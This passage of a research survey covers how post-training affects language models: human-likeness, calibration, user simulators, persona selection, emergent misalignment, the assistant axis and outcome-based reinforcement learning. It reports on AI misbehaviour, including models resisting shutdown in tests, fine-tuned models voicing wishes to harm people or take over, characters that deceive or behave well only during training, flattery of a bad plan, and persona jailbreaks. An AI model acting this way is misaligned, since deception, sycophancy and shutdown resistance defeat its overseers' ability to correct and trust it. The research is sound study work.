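The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with heuristics and biases, that base models may pick these up from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

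Telling a model about the participant made almost no difference. The researchers put an interview before the transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details where available, and this changed d by no more than 0.02 in either direction. The transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, which may be why these details added so little. Another possible reason, offered by Kang and colleagues, is that a few traits describe a large and varied group of people and hardly identify any one of them.

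### The next turn in a conversation

Kang and colleagues call a model that reproduces the mixture of human authors described earlier a "persona mixture model", and argue that base models are the closest available. To test this, they had models write a person's next turn in five collections of English dialogue. One came from Reddit, two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) from people's conversations with chatbots, and two (MultiWOZ and DialOp) from pairs of people doing a task such as planning a trip.

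One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. On Reddit, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a perplexity of 13.3 on the human replies and 21.2 on its own. The post-trained version had a perplexity of 86.0 on the human replies and 3.3 on its own, so it predicted its own replies very well and people's very poorly. The change was much smaller for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 10.7 to 13.4 on human replies, but it went in the same direction for all six pairs of models in the full results, on all five collections.

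A model that matched the distribution of human text would have about the same perplexity on human text as on its own. The base models come closer to this, but on Reddit they all had a higher perplexity on their own replies than on human ones, so their replies seem to be too varied.

The other main measure, MAUVE, compares a collection of human texts with a collection of generated ones. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, software sorts these lists into clusters, and the score reflects how similarly the two collections are spread over the clusters. The score falls if a model misses kinds of reply that people give or produces kinds that people rarely give. A score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable by this method.

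| Collection | Mistral base | Mistral post-trained | Qwen3 base | Qwen3 post-trained | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Base models did much worse on the two task-oriented collections than on the others. On MultiWOZ, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models even scored slightly higher than their base versions (0.75 against 0.71 for the larger model), although the post-trained models' perplexity on human replies was about four to five times as high.

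In one exchange from DialOp, a person had a private list of wishes for a trip, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. Both the person and the base model replied that they were fine. The post-trained model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. It treated the list as an instruction to carry out at once, whereas people mention their wishes over the course of the conversation.

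The last column of the table gives results for what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model. Base models sometimes drift off topic or lose track of what the speaker wants, so in the tandem a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model chooses one, which it must copy exactly. The post-trained Qwen3 chose among replies from the Mistral base model. This raised the score a great deal on MultiWOZ and lowered it slightly on three of the other collections.

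The result depended on the pairing. The MultiWOZ score was 0.40 with candidates from Qwen3's own base model, well below the 0.71 that this base model reached alone, and 0.10 with candidates from the post-trained Qwen3.

People may not notice these losses when they read one reply at a time. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges mistook a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. If the model were indistinguishable from people, the figure would be 50%, so the judges could tell the two apart but were wrong about which was human. A model that always gives the most typically human reply can be judged human more often than real people are, because real people's replies vary.

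### Assistants in the role of users

Developers often test an assistant by having another model play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants play this part badly. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer 61% of the time. Assistants prompted to play the user also rarely ended a conversation, and a detector almost always identified their messages as AI-written.

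The researchers then trained Llama base models on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The larger model, UserLM-8b, stayed in the user's role in 94% of the same tests. They also compared models on conversations from PRISM, which UserLM-8b was not trained on, giving each model a summary of what the user wanted. UserLM-8b's perplexity on the users' messages was 7.4, compared with 40.9 for its base model and 36.3 for the corresponding assistant.

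The paper also claims that better assistants make worse simulators, but the evidence for this is weaker. In its table of six measures, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three and worse on three, as did a Llama assistant with 8 billion parameters compared with one with 1 billion. However, the larger Llama assistant was a worse starting point for training a simulator than the smaller one, and base models were better starting points than either. A safer conclusion is that improving an assistant does not reliably improve its imitation of users.

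In those perplexity results, the untrained base model also did worse than the assistant, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found. The difference may come from the context the models were given. Naous and colleagues included the opening messages of conversations, where a base model has no earlier dialogue from which to infer who is writing, and they had tuned the assistants' prompts on WildChat. Kang's team tested only later turns on WildChat and gave the base models a plain transcript to continue. A base model seems to need a lot of context to predict one person well.

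When GPT-4o worked on programming and mathematics tasks in conversation with a simulated user, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% if UserLM-8b did. Real users are vague and change their requests, so the lower figure may well be more realistic. But some of the drop may come from the simulator's errors. UserLM-8b often added demands not in the original task, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) shows it ending a conversation before stating all of the task's requirements.

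### Calibration

Post-training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are correct. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct.

Pretraining encourages calibration, although calibration isn't its objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that an easy adjustment to a miscalibrated model's probabilities would reduce its loss. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and a model assigns 70% probability to the one it rates more likely, which is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so if the model can learn to make this adjustment, training should produce it.

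Rewarding correct answers removes this pressure, because the average reward is highest when the model always gives its most probable answer. For example, a reference model might split 60/40 between two answers, with each answer's reward equal to its chance of being right (0.6 and 0.4). With a KL penalty, the target distribution puts 65% on the more probable answer at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1. That answer is still right only 60% of the time, so training on the new objective makes the model overconfident.

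GPT-4 is the best-known early case of post-training making calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF had this effect even when they improved accuracy. It adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing.

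OpenAI's finding concerned multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many responses and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any answer format.

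Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran's team argues that this happens because a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. Long reasoning makes that prediction hard. A reasoning model's poor calibration may therefore come partly from the reasoning itself and not only from its training.

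*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that rewording a question changed the chat version's answers more. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases.

### When post-training improves prediction

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that base models usually predicted people's decisions better than post-trained models did in games lasting several rounds. People in these games bargained, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or chose whether to cooperate with a partner. For 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, the researchers correlated each model's predicted probabilities with 10,050 of these decisions. After excluding pairs that gave unusable predictions, the base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.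 The base models kept a large advantage when both models in a pair received the same prompt.

In games with only one round, however, post-trained models predicted people better in 57 comparisons and worse in 14, and in choices between lotteries they did better in 62 and worse in 28. The table shows the same reversal within the longer games.

| Game | First round, base wins : post-trained wins | Later rounds, base wins : post-trained wins |
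|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Price negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Trusting a seller | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart attribute this to a normative bias, in which post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of or that fits a theory of how people should act. People playing a game once tend to act roughly in line with game theory, but after several rounds they retaliate, return favours and act on reputations.

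The formula at the start of this section gives the same result. Suppose that in a one-round game 80% of people make the textbook move, the base model predicts 50%, and the reward for that move is higher by 1. At β = 1, tilting raises the prediction to 73% and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51. Now suppose that 80% of people retaliate after a betrayal, the base model predicts 70%, and the reward for forgiving is higher by 1. Tilting lowers the predicted rate of retaliation to 46% and raises the loss from 0.53 to 0.74.

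These results are harder to reconcile with Psych-201, where post-training reduced the fit in every domain, including economic games and risky choices. The two studies used different measures, and correlation hardly penalises overconfidence. If people choose A 70% of the time in one lottery and 30% in another, a model that predicts 99% and 1% correlates perfectly with them. Its log loss is 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% each time. A post-trained model can therefore correlate better with people's choices than its base model does while assigning those choices a lower likelihood. The transcripts in Psych-201 also include a participant's earlier choices, as the later rounds of the games do.

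### Training on what people do

What a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the target its developers choose. Centaur is evidence that fine-tuning does not in itself make a model less human-like. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's choices in Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that were not in its training data, they found that fine-tuning had improved its predictions by a d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be an improvement of anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, and is very unlikely to be a loss. UserLM-8b, also a fine-tuned base model, supports the same conclusion because it predicts users far better than the original.

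In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to make a useful assistant while keeping human responses as the target. They sort English and Chinese data into groups by language, kind of exchange and length, because people write differently when chatting than when answering a factual question. In SFT, each group counts equally, so if one group has 900 examples and another has 100, an example from the smaller group gets nine times the weight. A further stage adds a penalty to DPO for responses whose measurable features, such as length, fall outside the usual range for human responses in that group.

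The tests covered four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in both languages. In all eight cases, ordinary SFT on human responses raised a version of the MAUVE score, and ordinary DPO left it lower than SFT did. On the smallest model in English, for example, the score was 0.53 before training, 0.95 after SFT and 0.85 with DPO. Imitating people and satisfying preferences still conflicted in the modified DPO, which was designed to combine them. It scored lower than the SFT stage before it, though its answers often matched the reference answers better.

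### Which uses suffer

Someone who asks for a correct answer has no reason to want a typical human one, so a poorer fit to human behaviour does not harm most users of assistants. Poor calibration can still mislead them if they, or a program acting for them, use the model's confidence to judge how far to rely on it.

The loss matters most in research that uses models in place of people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart warn that simulated voters or consumers may behave in idealised ways, and that nobody will notice the error where real people behave that way too. An effect of d = 0.1 may not matter for a rough forecast, but it could matter in a study of behaviour that post-training suppresses, such as retaliation or a common reasoning mistake.

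Faults in simulated users can also carry over to the assistants trained with them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training assistants by reinforcement learning against different simulators and then testing them with people. The choice of simulator affected the assistant that people used. An assistant trained only with cooperative, articulate users may be badly prepared for other users.

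Base models have some of these problems too. A teacher might want to simulate a pupil who doesn't know something, or who solves a problem by a common wrong method. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them, because the models were trained on far more text than any pupil has read and tend to use that knowledge even when the simulated pupil would lack it.

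## Does matching good responses settle what kind of character answers?

Post-trained models predict people in general less well, but their own answers mostly read as the work of a single character, an assistant who is polite, careful and eager to help. Developers train this character largely by showing or rewarding good responses to many prompts. Even if a model fits those responses closely, it may be unclear how it will behave on other prompts.

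### The underdetermination argument

The argument that a good fit is not enough has four premises.

1. Training data contain good responses, or judgements of responses, for a limited set of prompts.
2. More than one character could have written the good responses.
3. Those characters would respond differently to some prompts outside the set.
4. The training loss depends only on responses to prompts in the set.

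A model would therefore have the same loss whichever of these characters it wrote as, so the loss cannot determine which one it will be. In RLHF, the reward model can score responses to new prompts, but the same argument applies because it also learned from a limited set of comparisons.

Suppose there are two characters, an adviser who wants people to be well informed and an approval seeker who wants people to think well of it. In training, a rater can check every answer.

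| Prompt | Adviser | Approval seeker |
|---|---|---|
| In training: a sum | Right answer | Right answer |
| In training: the moon landing for a six-year-old | Clear explanation | Clear explanation |
| In training: a user disputes a correct date | Keeps the date | Keeps the date |
| Not in training: a user is proud of a bad business plan | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan |

Suppose also that a base model, given the opening of an assistant's turn, puts a weight of 0.6 on the adviser, 0.2 on the approval seeker and 0.2 on a careless writer who gives the good response only half the time. If training works like Bayes' rule, each example multiplies a character's weight by the probability that the character would write it. After ten examples, the careless writer has almost no weight, the adviser has about 75% and the approval seeker has about 25%. Ten thousand more examples would not change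 this 3 to 1 ratio. A second base model that started with the adviser's and approval seeker's weights swapped would fit the training set equally well, but it would praise the business plan 75% of the time instead of 25%.

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because real characters rarely agree exactly. If the adviser were only 1% more likely than another character to give each good response, a thousand such responses would multiply the odds in the adviser's favour by about 21,000. A large and varied dataset may therefore rule out most of the alternatives. It is less likely to rule out a character that behaves well because it is in training, since that character deliberately gives the same responses as the good one. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) notes that many possible characters, some of them deceptive, would produce nothing objectionable during training.

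### A persona selected from the corpus

One view is that the base model fills in the parts of the character that the post-training data don't specify. On this view, post-training selects a persona that the base model can already write as, then refines it.

The earliest version of the Assistant needed no post-training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request and let a base model write the Assistant's next turn, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recount in *The Persona Selection Model*. If we think of the model as a mixture of authors, the prompt changed only how much weight each author received.

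*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the writer janus, popularised the distinction between a language model, the simulator, and the characters it produces, the simulacra. Lambert traces the use of this distinction to describe assistants to a January 2023 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander argues that punishing a simulator for bad characters leaves it simulating a single good one, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues likewise described chatbots as playing roles.

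The difficulty, according to nostalgebraist's essay, is that the assistant role was nearly empty. A summary in *jan s shortform* explains that the corpus contained no helpful AI assistants when developers first asked models to write as one, and that a short description and some training only lightly constrained the character. The rest emerged as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models. Nostalgebraist proposes that developers instead write a complete character, whose helpfulness would follow from the rest of its personality.

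Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, gave the view its current name, the persona selection model. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the system behaves. They expect training to reuse personas because that is a simple way to fit the data. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations in which the Assistant does things a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. They compare this reuse of personas to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

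They also give examples of behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it said the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Both examples are hand-picked, and the second prompt strongly suggested a sinister goal. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter public statement, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

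### A policy that no author resembles

The rival view is that training rewards any policy that scores well, and that policy need not resemble any author in the corpus. People often picture such a model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from imitating a person. Networks that started from random parameters have reached superhuman skill at chess, shogi and Go this way, without any human games. It is less clear whether post-training a language model does anything similar. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, and another in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. They expect tendencies that belong to no persona to become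 more likely as post-training increases, though they had not noticed personas becoming a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

A system can also have a tendency that none of its personas has. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies. It could also learn to write as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then conceal information even though neither character is dishonest, since Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked about them.

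The most direct evidence for the rival view comes from text in which the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, then let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's report of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, including some with the two sides swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each side a probability of about 50%. A pure simulator of users should not have this bias. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would reconcile the persona view with the result but make that view less precise.

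Post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack, often connected with refusals or the chat template. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of features. On the strictest persona view, fine-tuning only reweights existing authors, as in the Bayesian example. That view seems too strong given these new features, and Marks and colleagues reject it. But these few features could belong to an extended persona as easily as to an alien policy.

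A comment on *the void* raises another difficulty for the persona view. The assistant says, when asked, that it would not resist being shut down, but models have resisted shutdown in tests. The commenter infers that the character a model has internalised may differ from the one its developers described.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues described training a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, and it was emergent because none of the training examples contained such desires.

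On the persona view, the examples were evidence about who was writing. Suppose a base model initially assigns a careful programmer 1,000 times the probability of a malicious one, and that the careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50, so after two such programs the malicious programmer is the more likely author. On the rival view, it may have been easier for training to change a general mechanism, such as the one that avoids harm, than to add an exception for code. On both views, the damage should spread beyond code.

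One way to test the persona view is to keep the responses the same and change only what they imply about the writer. In inoculation prompting, researchers add a request for insecure code to each training prompt. A careful programmer would also comply with such a request, so the responses should be little evidence of malice, and the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. However, a general mechanism for avoiding harm might also be less involved when the user has asked for the code, so the result favours the persona view without ruling out this explanation.

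The experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used the same training data with different system messages, the instructions that come before a conversation. The trained behaviour generalised more narrowly when the training message evoked a persona further from the default one, as measured in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This fits the idea that training changes a particular persona and affects others according to how closely they are related to it. But a message that evokes a distant persona may also be unusual text, which would give any policy a clear signal for when to apply what it has learned.

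*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), whose results Marks and colleagues summarise, examined misaligned models with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. The paper reports a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after misaligned fine-tuning. Steering the model by directly strengthening this feature increased the misbehaviour, and weakening the feature suppressed it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

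In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and it weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of responses and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misbehavior. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

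The persona view predicts that these features would match old stories well, which would be surprising if post-training had built a new policy from nothing. However, sarcasm and deception are traits, not whole characters, and training could combine old traits into a policy that no author ever had. Marks and colleagues add that features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much post-training reuses.

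The damage also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This was true of activations from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model. The insecure code could have come from an author who was malicious, joking or incompetent, and the earlier model may help determine which interpretation prevails on each question.

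### The assistant axis

If the assistant is one persona among many, it should have a place among the others in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that place in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five prompts per role, and averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the role. This gave one or two vectors per role, depending on how fully the model played it. They found the directions along which these vectors varied most.

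The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 spanning the roles along this direction, the default assistant was 0.03 from the evaluator and consultant end. On the next nine directions, it was never closer than 0.27 to either end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over roles that the model fully played. This axis pointed in nearly the same direction as the main one.

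A policy built during post-training might correspond to a direction with no clear meaning in the base model. To test this, the researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of their base models, and had the base models complete the phrase "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to come largely from kinds of helpful people in the pretraining text, and to acquire other associations, such as being an AI, later. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotions, which researchers could read from a base model's activations as accurately as from those of its instruction-tuned version.

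These results fit the selection view well, but the method was unlikely to find evidence for the rival view. Lu and colleagues built their map from role-play, so it shows where the assistant lies among roles and could easily miss a tendency that is not a role. In ordinary conversations, the map accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

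The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. After they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, and steering towards the assistant made them much less effective.

A model can also drift along the axis when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position far better than it predicted how much the model had moved since its previous response. Kang and colleagues write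 that instruction tuning makes a model's personality largely independent of context, but these results suggest that the independence is limited. Lu and colleagues write that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region.

Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers on the next turn, at between 0.39 and 0.52. It does not measure harmfulness itself, since an angel and a demon were about equally far away and the demon gave more harmful answers. To keep models near the assistant, the researchers limited how far their activations could fall along the axis:

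h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises the position to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Applying this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

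### Pretraining on stories about AI

The persona view implies that text about AI should influence an assistant's character, because the assistant is an AI and the corpus describes how AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varying the text about AI in the data. One model received ordinary data, and another received the same data with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

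In each of the test's 4,174 scenarios, the model was an AI assistant choosing between one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in only some of the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
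| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These figures alone do not show which of the two views is right, because a base model trained on many stories about well-behaved AIs should predict that an AI will behave well. But if post-training builds its own policy, giving the models the same post-training should make them similar, whereas if it refines a persona, some of their differences should remain.

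Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 comparisons. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This resembles the example of two base models with different weights on the adviser and the approval seeker. Safety examples made up less than a tenth of the post-training data and mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They did not target risks such as an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers, so pretraining had more influence on how the models behaved in those areas.

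One result fits the simple persona account badly. A model trained throughout on extra stories about misaligned AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added such stories only late in base training, the increase in misalignment persisted through post-training.

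Training on text about aligned AIs also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. The odds in the earlier example suggest why there could be very little protection, even though the persona view seems to predict some. If each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, a model that starts with odds ten times lower needs at most one more example to make up the difference.

The researchers used small models, trained each version only once, and included no reinforcement learning in post-training. A model's choice between two written actions may not predict what it does when it can act. More extensive or better-targeted post-training might remove the differences.

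### Equal fit and different behaviour

If developers could specify P(helpful response | instruction) for every possible instruction, and a model matched it everywhere, no question about the character's responses would remain. But training only measures the match on the prompts it includes, weighted by how common they are. Suppose one training prompt in 100,000 separates the adviser from the approval seeker, and a model writing as the wrong one has a loss of 4.6 on it instead of 0.1. Its average loss is only 0.000045 higher, which a developer would never notice.

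The way a developer trains a model can also change how its behaviour generalises. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports fine-tuning five instruction-tuned models to adopt personas, including an unsafe one. The rate at which a model showed the persona on prompts like those in training often predicted the rate on different prompts. The relation was roughly a straight line when the researchers converted both rates to positions on a normal curve. For the unsafe persona, the line was steeper when they updated only three early layers than when they updated only three later ones.

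Two models with the same result on familiar prompts can differ a great deal on new ones if their lines have different slopes. In an invented example, two methods both make a model show the persona on 90% of prompts like those in training, a position of 1.28 on the normal curve. If the lines have slopes of 1 and 0.5 and both have an intercept of −1, the persona appears on 61% of other prompts with the first method and 36% with the second.

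Such alternatives can be hard to reach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for a model that fitted the training data at least as well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no strong example. Many models may fit the data equally well in principle, but training from the same starting point tends to produce similar ones.

Developers can still influence which character their data suggest by choosing between responses that do the same job. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the instructions, so a rater who cared only about secrecy would score them equally. But the first is a lie, and the persona selection model predicts that training on it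 would make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

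## Does the framing hold for training on checked outcomes and long tasks?

An automatic check can cover even less than a rater who cares only about secrecy. For a mathematics problem, it usually covers only the final answer. Developers use these checks, called verifiable rewards, to train models to reason and to train agents, which work through a task in many steps by running code or using other software. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning closely fitted the formula P(helpful response | instruction), but training on checked outcomes no longer relies on human judgement. Training on conversations and long tasks also no longer fits the formula's assumption of a single response to a prompt from a fixed set.

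### Correctness as the target

In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, outcome training targets the current model's own correct responses. This target is defined without reference to how people reason. Two solutions that end in the right number earn the same reward, even if one is a textbook proof and the other contains two mistakes that cancel out. Human reasoning affects training only through the starting model, which learned it from text and writes the solutions that training reinforces.

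Researchers disagree about whether training on checked outcomes can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more likely. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so even before this training it could write any proof, given enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this and ask what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

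Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

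| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on a single attempt. By 16 attempts, the base model is ahead because it still has a reasonable chance of solving the harder problem.

Yue and colleagues found crossings like this one throughout their experiments. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training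 run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass several tests, and the curves followed the same pattern there.

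By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can supply reasoning that the base model lacks, while current outcome training does not extend what the base model can already do.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence on its own, since solving 19 problems instead of 20 on a 30-problem test would give the same percentages.

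### Sharpening without training

If outcome training mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, then sharpening it directly should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing solutions from the base model's distribution raised to a power:

π(y) = π0(y)^α / Z

They used α = 4, so a solution that was twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This is a tilted distribution with β = 1/3, whose reward is the base model's log probability for the solution. The method requires no training or answer checking.

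Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Under the power distribution with α = 2, the first opening has a 57% chance, because 0.4² is more than 3 × 0.2². Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each opening's total probability instead, giving 0.4² and 0.6², so the first opening has only a 31% chance.

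Karan and Du's program repeatedly picks a random point in a partial solution and rewrites everything after it. It then uses a standard statistical rule to keep or reject the new version, favouring text with a higher probability under the base model. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on one attempt. The GRPO version was trained on mathematics problems similar to those in MATH500.

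| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power distribution | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

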